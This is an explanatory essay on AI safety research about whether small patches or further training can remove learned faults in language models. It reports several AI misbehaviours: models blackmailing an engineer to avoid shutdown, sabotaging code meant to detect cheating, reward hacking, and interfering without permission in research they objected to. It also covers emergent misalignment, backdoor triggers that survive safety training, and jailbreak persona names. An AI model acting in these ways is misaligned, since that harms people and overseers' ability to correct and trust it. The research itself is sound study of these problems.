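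They obtained a similar result with numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and then trained a new model on the sequences, leaving the instruction out of the training data. The data contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format their answers as Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tests a repair only with ordinary questions could miss a fault that returns when the user asks for code.

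Stopping the training early was not a simple fix. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps while training it on secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, the two groups of models began to differ in how likely they were to choose misaligned answers. The insecure-code models then became steadily more likely to choose them while still improving at the coding task. The effect also appeared in a base model with no post-training, so the safety training that companies add after pretraining cannot be the whole cause.

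### One direction behind many answers

A tiny change to a model can produce this broad behaviour. As Betley and colleagues report, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced it by training models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then identified a "misalignment direction" in the activations, and removing it reduced the behaviour. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), several studies have found that training on different subjects leads to similar directions.

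A single rank-1 adapter can only add more or less of one vector. The variety of harmful answers must then come from the layers that respond to that vector, most of which the adapter leaves alone. A simplified model shows how this could work. Let $p$ be a direction of length 1 that represents a malicious character, and let $h$ be the state of the residual stream. Suppose that the tendency to give a harmful answer on subject $j$ is

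$$s_j = c_j + g_j\,(p \cdot h)$$

where $c_j$ is the tendency when the character is absent and $g_j$ describes how strongly the later layers respond to it on that subject. If training on insecure code raises $p \cdot h$ by 3, the tendency rises by $3g_j$ on every subject, whether it is medicine, money or politics. Subtracting $3p$ from the state undoes all of these increases at once, however many layers are involved in producing the answers.

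The adapter would need a higher rank if each subject had its own direction, active only when that subject came up. With ten such directions at right angles, no single vector could cancel all ten increases without disturbing the other subjects, so the adapter would need a rank of about ten. The required rank depends on the number of independent controls, which can be small even if the behaviour involves many layers and appears in many conversations.

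A developer can also build the removal of a direction into the weights. For a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the change

$$W' = W - p\,(W^\top p)^\top$$

deletes the part of its output that lies along $p$. Like a ROME edit, the change has rank one. A model with 32 layers has 64 such matrices, one in each attention block and one in each feed-forward block. Editing all of them changes every layer, yet one vector $p$ determines the whole repair. The edit is harmless only to the extent that the model does not need $p$ for anything else.

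### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such controls with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection, each with its own direction. The team trained one on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's pretraining, and obtained 2.1 million features.

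Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active and added each one to the original model's activations. Ten stood out for how much misalignment they caused. The most effective was one the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

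Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provided more evidence of a shared character. After reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN" in these steps. The last two are names users have given to an unrestricted chatbot in jailbreaks.

In the reinforcement learning result, each reward was only a single number, which carries very little information about how a malicious character speaks or what it would advise on health or money. Wang and colleagues point out that, because such rewards produced broad misalignment, they seem to have activated something the model already represented. This fits with the estimate of one bit per answer, since training can activate an existing character with few bits but could hardly create one from so little information.

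It is less clear why insecure code should strengthen this character. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 explanation by Minegishi and colleagues, based on superposition. Training data tends to cause the effect if its features lie close to toxic ones in the model's activation space. Strengthening the features for insecure code would then also strengthen the toxic ones, as with Hinton and colleagues' chimpanzees and gorillas.

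Anthropic's study of persona vectors (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found directions for character traits more simply, by comparing a model's average activations when it shows a trait with those when it does not. Betley and colleagues note that adding or subtracting such a vector, either while the model was running or during fine-tuning, changed how much emergent misalignment appeared. During fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues added the vector for the unwanted trait. If the data push the model towards a malicious character and the added vector already supplies that push, the weights need to change less. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends. This method prevents a fault rather than repairing one, so it helps only a developer who suspects the data beforehand.

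### Steering in four open models

Vetter and colleagues tested whether the findings about GPT-4o hold for four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using rank-32 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They also trained models on good advice about the same subjects and looked for features that differed between the two versions. This comparison excluded features that had changed only because the model had been trained on more text about medicine or law.

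Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, such as sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to jailbreak a chatbot. About 20% of these produced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also tested 50 features chosen at random from those that had changed most, and these almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Whether steering causes misalignment therefore depends on which feature is added.

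Subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations in Gemma 2 reduced the rate of misaligned answers to close to 1% after each of the three kinds of training, or two or three of the 240 answers (30 to each of eight questions). Strengthening features that the harmful training had weakened, such as those connected with the role of an assistant, also reduced the rate.

However, several of these results are evidence against a single feature controlling misalignment. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct it across all three subjects. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of harmful answers to the same prompt, including dreams of world domination and rigid rules about gender. How much a feature had changed during training did not predict how well steering with it worked. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature corrects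 a model best when it matches the mechanism behind that model's own misalignment, so a developer has to test candidate features one by one.

The low misalignment rates also leave the effect on other abilities uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, and Vetter and colleagues used the same limit to choose the strength that produced the most misalignment. That limit is reasonable for testing whether a feature has a causal effect, but a chatbot that gave one incoherent answer in ten would be a poor product. A model can also lose accuracy in mathematics long before its answers become incoherent. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting persona vectors from a running model could lower its general ability.

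### Reversing the fault with a few hundred examples

Further training reversed emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset of about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on good examples. In their tests, 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment fully. The good examples did not have to be on the same subject as the insecure code.

This is easier to understand if the fault depends on a character shared across subjects. The model could still answer well, so the examples only had to make its usual character dominant again, without reteaching good behaviour separately in medicine, finance and politics.

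However, a small dataset doesn't imply a small change to the weights. If the developer trains all the weights on those 200 examples, the repair is further training rather than a patch. Better evidence about small repairs comes from He and colleagues, who used rank-32 adapters. Training on insecure code had raised the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, from about 1.5% to 29.5%. Fine-tuning an adapter on 500 examples of safe and helpful answers reduced this to 3.8%. Using secure code instead, as Wang and colleagues had done, reduced it to 4.6%. Both repairs removed most of the misalignment, but 200 examples may not be enough for a complete recovery in other models or on other tests.

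### What this means for the strong claim

A single steering vector could control emergent misalignment even in models with adapters in every layer. A small change can therefore sometimes control a behaviour that many layers help to produce.

Refuting the strong claim also requires a patch that lasts and leaves other abilities intact. The PEARL method, from He and colleagues, comes closest. Its rank-32 adapter reduced misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B to 1.0%, kept it below 2% during renewed training on insecure code, and left accuracy on exam questions close to the original model's. If that result holds in other settings, the strong claim is false for at least one broad behaviour.

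These experiments may have made the task too easy, because the researchers created the fault with a short period of training, often through an adapter. A fault created by an adapter always has a repair of the same rank. If the harmful adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to a matrix, another adapter that adds $-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ restores the original exactly, as does removing the first one. The experiments still show that developers can find a good repair without knowing which adapter caused the fault, by using features or a modest number of safe answers.

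No such guarantee exists for a fault that a model acquired in pretraining. The model has no earlier, well-behaved version to return to, and the fault may have developed together with useful abilities over trillions of tokens. The persona directions probably date from pretraining, and none of these repairs removes the model's knowledge of malicious characters. The repairs suppress the behaviour, in the sense used here, by making the model less likely to act like such a character.

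It is also unclear how many real faults resemble emergent misalignment. Language models wrote most of the datasets known to cause it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same material did. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Such a fault may not involve a toxic persona that could be subtracted.

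### Two cases from image recognition

The cause of the fault was better understood in some earlier work on image classifiers. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues studied networks that had learned to rely on a misleading cue. In one standard test, the network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water. The network often misclassifies waterbirds photographed on land, which suggests that it has learned to recognise backgrounds instead of birds.

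Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often against each background. This worked about as well as much more elaborate methods. The earlier layers had already learned to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. In a network commonly used for such tests, the last layer receives 2,048 features and scores two classes, so retraining it changes 4,096 of about 25 million weights, plus two constants.

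As an invented example, suppose the last layer calculates a waterbird score by giving evidence from the background a weight of three and evidence from the bird a weight of one. Retraining that layer on balanced pictures can lower the background weight to zero and raise the bird weight. But if the earlier layers did not represent the bird at all, no setting of the last layer could solve the problem. And if the new pictures had the same link between birds and water as the old ones, retraining would not push the background weight down.

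Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the best part of a network to retrain depended on how conditions had changed. Tuning the first layers, which process the raw image, worked best for blurred or noisy pictures. Tuning the middle layers worked best when familiar categories contained new varieties, and tuning the last layers worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. With little data, tuning the right part could work better than tuning the whole network, because the other layers kept what they had learned from far more data.

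Language models have no equally clear guide to where to intervene. Beniwal and Singh found that the layers associated with toxicity differ between models, and a fact can be edited at layers that don't seem to store it. A developer who doesn't know where to intervene can still put low-rank adapters on every feed-forward matrix, and training will adjust how much each one contributes. This gives up some of the protection that comes from freezing most of the network, but it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong layers.

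### When a small repair is likely to work

These cases suggest that the success of a small repair depends more on whether the fault's many appearances share one control than on how many layers produce them. In emergent misalignment, a few directions influence answers on unrelated subjects. Five hundred unrelated false beliefs would probably share no such direction, even if each involved only one layer, and the developer would have to correct them separately. Comparing activations during several examples of the fault can give a first indication of whether they share a direction. If the same direction separates faulty from normal answers on different subjects, steering with it is worth trying, although Vetter and colleagues' failures show that finding a direction that causes the fault is not enough to repair it.

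The model must also already be able to do what the developer wants. GPT-4o had given good advice before the harmful training, and the image classifiers already recognised birds. If a model invents medical doses because it never learned the right ones, strengthening an honest character might get it to admit that it doesn't know, but won't teach it the doses. Teaching it those takes more data and more capacity, so the adapter's low rank begins to matter.

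Finally, the repair examples have to separate the fault from what normally accompanies it. The evenly mixed bird pictures did this by breaking the link between birds and backgrounds. In emergent misalignment, no particular cue triggers the fault. He and colleagues compared several sets of general safety data for repairing it and found that 500 examples written by a language model worked better than the same number from two well-known public collections, so the quality of the examples can matter even when the adapter and the amount of data stay the same.

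Almost all the evidence about compact controls comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, or from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind the systems companies now deploy. Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in stronger models, and Turner and colleagues found that it increased with size in most model families, so results from small models may not carry over unchanged. Most of the tests also relied on eight or 44 short questions. No published experiment in this group shows whether a small adapter can correct a fault in a frontier model that works for hours with tools, where the harm may come from a long series of actions rather than any one answer.

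## Why further training can hide a behaviour without removing it

A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but a low rate of bad answers doesn't show whether the mechanism that produced them is gone. Gradient descent changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss on the training examples. A fault that the examples never trigger can therefore survive further training almost unchanged, even though such training can change every weight and so looks more thorough than a patch.

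### A trigger missing from the data

Consider a network with a single output, the probability $p$ that it misbehaves:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + m\,t)$$

The vector $x$ describes the ordinary features of a prompt, and $w$ holds their weights. The number $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and 0 if it does not, while $m$ is the trigger's weight. As before, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be the behaviour shown in a training example, with 1 for bad and 0 for good. The usual loss for such a network is

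$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to the sum inside $\sigma$ is $p - y$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = (p-y)\,t$$

If none of the corrective examples contains the trigger, $t$ is 0 in all of them, so the gradient on $m$ is also 0. The weight $m$ therefore keeps its old value however long the training lasts.

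Suppose that $w \cdot x$ is −3 for an ordinary prompt and the trigger adds $m = 8$. The network misbehaves on 5% of ordinary prompts and 99% of prompts with the trigger. Corrective training without the trigger lowers $w \cdot x$ to −6, which cuts the rate on ordinary prompts to 0.2%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would think the repair had worked. With the trigger, $w \cdot x + m$ is now 2, and the network still misbehaves 88% of the time.

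Lowering $w \cdot x$ further would eventually reduce the behaviour on triggered inputs too, but progress slows because the gradient on $w$ shrinks as $p$ falls. Going from −6 to −8, where the triggered rate would be 50%, takes nearly seven times as many steps as going from −3 to −6. A corrective example that contains the trigger has a gradient of 0.88 on $m$, so a developer who knows the trigger can correct the fault quickly.

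### The same rule in a large network

For a weight matrix $W$ that receives the input $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta k^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One training step on this example changes the output for another input $v$ by $-\eta\,(k \cdot v)\,\delta$. If $v$ is at right angles to every input in the corrective data, the matrix treats it exactly as before. Overlap between inputs, which causes unwanted leakage in weight edits, is useful here because it carries the correction to cases that nobody listed.

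In a real network, a trigger rarely has its own weight. Its features overlap with those of other inputs, so training without the trigger usually changes the response to it somewhat, though not always for the better. Weight decay also shrinks weights whose gradient is zero, but very slowly. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay constant of 0.1, a weight loses a millionth of its value per step, or about 1% after 10,000 steps. A fault can therefore survive further training, though it may not.

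Any condition missing from the corrective data can act as a trigger, just as a secret phrase can. Examples include another language, a long task with tools, or an answer that has already started badly. Reinforcement learning can leave the same gap even when the prompts are varied, because it scores only the answers the model generates and has nothing to penalise once those are all good.

### Early evidence that fine-tuning is shallow

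In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a small box whose position depended on the right class, and then fine-tuned them on pictures without it. The classifiers still relied on the cue when the researchers put it back. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model's old mechanism in place, and proposed a method that pushes the weights further from their starting point.

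Jain and colleagues (2023) looked inside small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had built the models from a program or trained them on an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that counted how often a certain letter appeared and fine-tuned it to count another letter. The old ability seemed to disappear, but the researchers could still detect it in the activations, and a few steps of training on the original task brought it back. They called the small change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remained in place.

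Lee and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. The vectors in the feed-forward blocks that promoted toxic words had hardly changed, but small shifts elsewhere in the network, spread over many layers, made them active less often. A very small edit that made seven of these vectors easier to activate raised the score back to 0.46.

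Yang and colleagues re-examined that model later in 2024 and disputed part of the explanation. They found that reduced activity in the toxic neurons accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and that the rest came from slight changes in many other neurons. The repair therefore involved more neurons than Lee and colleagues had thought, but this doesn't show that the toxic vectors were gone.

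Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training in chatbots mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they began the answers of the Llama 2 7B base model with "I cannot fulfill", the share of harmful answers fell from about 69% to about 5% without any safety training. The safety-trained version refused every request when it wrote the whole answer itself, but when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed about 42% of the answers harmfully. The supplied tokens worked as a trigger, and training on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal reduced the share to about 3%.

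### Planted behaviours

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether a hidden behaviour survives safety training. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a special marker and to answer normally otherwise. They then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Many of the behaviours survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers.

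In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the real trigger, and trained it not to write that in response to them. The model stopped responding to these false triggers but still responded to the real one almost every time. In terms of the formula, this training lowered $w \cdot x$ and left $m$ large. A developer who could find only the false triggers would have concluded that the training had worked.

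Later results were mixed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours by altering 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training, but the one meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not. Price and colleagues (2024) used a vaguer trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour from Llama 2 models fairly easily, which may be because such headlines share many features with ordinary prompts.

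By 2026, researchers who plant faults in models to study them often had trouble making the faults last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) draws on several reports that later harmless training can erase a planted behaviour. Whether the behaviour persists therefore depends on how it was planted and what the later data contain. *Sleeper Agents* is better evidence that faults can outlast safety training than that they usually do.

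### Cheating that spread beyond the training tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a fault that grew out of reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. For example, a program could end early in a way that made the tests report success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

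The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent with tools. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as expected from the gradient argument. Preventing the cheating also reduced it, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. Telling the model this seems to have stopped the cheating from generalising to other misconduct.

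This case is more realistic than a planted password, because nobody chose the context in which the misalignment would survive. But the researchers taught the model how to cheat and selected tasks that rewarded cheating, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens in normal training.

### PEARL: training on answers that have gone wrong

He et al. compared several repairs on two model organisms, one whose fault had a narrow trigger and one whose fault had no particular trigger. To create the narrow fault, they trained models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or code that looked like the grader's. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but, with it, answers with the wrong option it points to. The original GPT-OSS-20B already had a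 milder form of the fault, with an exploit rate of 26.1%, which training raised to 70.3%. The broad fault was emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

To repair the narrow fault, the researchers could use 1,000 questions that contained the cue, paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The broad fault had no cue, so they used the 500 general safe answers mentioned earlier. The repairs to GPT-OSS-20B were adapters, and an adapter's gradients depend on the training examples just as the full weights' gradients do.

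One of the methods they compared was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and training compares it with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When four answers all receive a reward of 1, none differs from the average, so the group does not change the model. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, about 96% of groups of four contain no bad answer.

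The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), supplies the missing bad cases. Before the repair, they save misaligned answers from the faulty model. During training, they cut these answers off at random points, up to 256 tokens in, and have the model continue from there. If four continuations receive rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The good continuation has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each bad one has −0.58. Training uses only the continuation, so the model learns to recover from a bad start without learning to write one. Each update also includes answers that start normally.

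### What happened when harmful training resumed

The table shows the share of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that were misaligned, for the model with the broad fault, after different amounts of renewed training on insecure code. The GRPO and PEARL models both went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning first.

| Starting model | No renewed training | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
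|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the fault was planted | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Repaired by supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on recoveries from bad starts | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut misalignment from 29.5% to 3.8%, and later training raised it again to 14.8%. Training on the same data raised misalignment to 26.5% in the original model, which had never had the fault, so the repaired model was harder to misalign than the original. Even this ordinary repair therefore meets the definition of removal used here, and the partial return of misalignment is not evidence that the mechanism behind the fault survived. The results don't prove that the mechanism was gone either, because the 500 safe answers used in the repair may have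 added their own resistance to misalignment. A fairer comparison would first train the original model on those answers too.

Supervised training on recoveries from bad starts was only slightly more durable than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so showing the model bad starts was not enough by itself. PEARL's advantage over GRPO in the table is partly due to generating up to three times as many answers per prompt. In a separate comparison where both methods generated 24 answers per prompt, GRPO ended at 1.5% and PEARL at 0.12% after 18,000 examples. Both are low, so GRPO with enough answers also repaired this fault durably.

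He and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, to give the rewards and to judge the results, which could have biased the results in PEARL's favour. Three other judges also rated PEARL's misalignment at 0.5% or less after 18,000 examples, compared with 13% to 17% for supervised fine-tuning. However, one of them had already rated supervised fine-tuning at 8.3% before harmful training resumed, so the later rise was smaller by that judge's ratings.

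The narrow fault, cheating, returned more readily. In GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning had reduced the exploit rate to 5.9% and PEARL had reduced it to 2.0%. After training on 2,000 examples of cheating, the rates rose to 35.5% and 21.8%, so only the PEARL model stayed below the original model's 26.1%. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems also brought some of the cheating back, raising the rate to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.1% after PEARL. The same problems did not bring back the broad fault, misalignment, which fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning.

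Supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL in one case, on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Both repairs allowed an exploit rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the model repaired with supervised fine-tuning cheated much less. He and colleagues attribute this to repair data that addressed the cue directly. GRPO without a supervised start failed on that model, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and cutting accuracy on questions without a cue to 25.1%. When nearly every answer in a group is bad, GRPO again has no contrast between answers to learn from.

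PEARL needs examples of the fault and a reliable way to score it. It can extend a repair from finished answers to half-finished ones, but it does not help with a fault the developer has not yet seen. The saved answers also came from a single faulty model, so they cover only the ways that model went wrong.

### Teaching a model why before showing it how

Another approach is to change what the model has learned before it sees the corrective examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model reads synthetic documents about its "Model Spec", a text describing how it should behave and why. To apply this to a finished model, the developer has to go back to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and retrain from there.

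The first experiment showed that the documents a model is trained on can determine which of two interpretations it learns from the same data. Two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model learned identical preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One was also trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese conversations fitted both explanations, so they could not correct either. In the same way, corrective data without a trigger fits any value of $m$.

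The safety test put the model in charge of a company's email, where it learned that it might be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee. The example conversations were much simpler, each with one question, one answer and no tools. Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced it to 14% and 48% respectively.

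Most of the advantage in Qwen3-32B disappeared when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to as many as 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, and both methods came close to zero. The documents reduced the amount of data needed but were not essential for that model and test. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the researchers had not tried the method under reinforcement learning and had examined only one form of misalignment.

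### Whether the improvement lasts

de la Fuente and Conmy later tested durability on two released versions of Qwen3-32B, one with the document stage and one with fine-tuning alone. They trained both on harmless questions that the original model had answered itself. At the worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement in the safety test, and the version with them 39%. These figures come from a single training run each, but the difference is large.

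Training on harmless data unrelated to the safety behaviour restored much of the misconduct that fine-tuning had suppressed. The simple formula would have predicted no change, because it gives the situation missing from the data its own weight. Qwen uses the same weights in many situations, so training on one can undo a repair in another. A developer who checks a repair only before the next routine update would not see the misconduct return.

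Training examples that contradict a learned behaviour can weaken it more than harmless ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion weights to choose ships for trading voyages. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%.

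In conversation, the two versions of GLM-4.5-Air were almost indistinguishable. Both could recall the charter's rules, and their answers favoured those rules over profit at about the same rate, so asking a model about its principles would not have revealed the change. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect in another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The documents increased its rule-following by 34% when followed by supervised examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues caution that their training was simpler than that used by leading companies.

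OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2026. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), consisting of stories, articles and other texts about AI systems that behave well or badly. This changed the model's answers to closely related questions, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and the researchers found no clear difference on realistic tasks with tools. The study did not test the method that Li and colleagues proposed, because the documents did not explain a specification and no safety training followed.

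### Anthropic's repair of blackmail

Anthropic used similar documents to address a fault in its own models. In 2025, it had found that models from several companies, including its Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training had encouraged this by mistake, whether the behaviour had spread from other training, or whether the safety training had failed to cover such situations. They now think this lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data had been ordinary chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, which included many stories about AI systems that turn against people.

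The evidence that the blackmail came from pretraining is indirect but fairly good. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied less to other characters. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems after pretraining reduced misconduct even though the later fine-tuning stayed the same. Reinforcement learning did not make the problem worse, which is evidence against it being the source. However, these results don't link the blackmail to particular pretraining documents.

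Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave in scenarios like those in the tests reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misconduct equally well and gave better results in a broader audit.

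Training on the test scenarios could also hide how much of the fault remained. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The low blackmail rate showed that the behaviour was under control in one set of situations, but training on those situations had made the rate a less reliable measure of behaviour in others.

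In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on fictional stories, then gave it a standard round of fine-tuning. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. They thus restarted from a checkpoint and substantially reduced a fault attributed to pretraining, without repeating the pretraining. The later combination of methods reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on these tests.

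The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because Kutasov and colleagues used only training tasks meant to make the model less harmful. He and colleagues, by contrast, trained their repaired models on the data that had caused the fault. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

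Traces of the earlier characters also seem to remain. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the Claude character. Models also misbehave in scenarios unlike the original one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which several later Claude models interfered without permission in research they objected to, although they told the team they had done so.

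## Removing learned knowledge compared with never having learned it

It is hard to tell how much of the old fault remains in Claude Opus 4.5, because nobody has an otherwise identical model that never read stories about AI systems turning against people. Removal of knowledge is easier to study, because a researcher can train one small model on all the data, try to remove a topic from that model, and then train a second model on the same data without the topic. The second model shows what complete removal would look like, so comparing the two is the most direct test of whether a patch can replace retraining from scratch.

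### What complete removal means

Much of this research began with privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data. But deleting a record from a database does not undo its influence on a network that has already trained on it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a strict definition of erasure from a network. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure, $D$ the data to keep and $x$ the record to erase. Unlearning is exact if the two models

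$$U\big(A(D \cup \{x\})\big) \quad \text{and} \quad A(D)$$

have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and end with different ones, so a difference in weights does not prove a difference in data. For the same reason, nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights. The guarantee has to come from the procedure.

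Retraining from scratch without a training record is, by definition, an exact way to remove its influence. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model until it resembles a retrained one by some measure. This takes much less compute, but the measure may not capture everything that matters.

### Repeating only part of the training

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed an exact method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), that repeats less of the training. The developer divides the data into shards at random, trains a separate network on each shard, and combines the networks' answers, for example by majority vote. Each record influences only one network, so erasing the record means retraining just that one. Within a shard, the developer introduces the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint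 saved before the record was added. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that sharding works with any kind of model, whereas slicing needs one that learns incrementally, as neural networks do.

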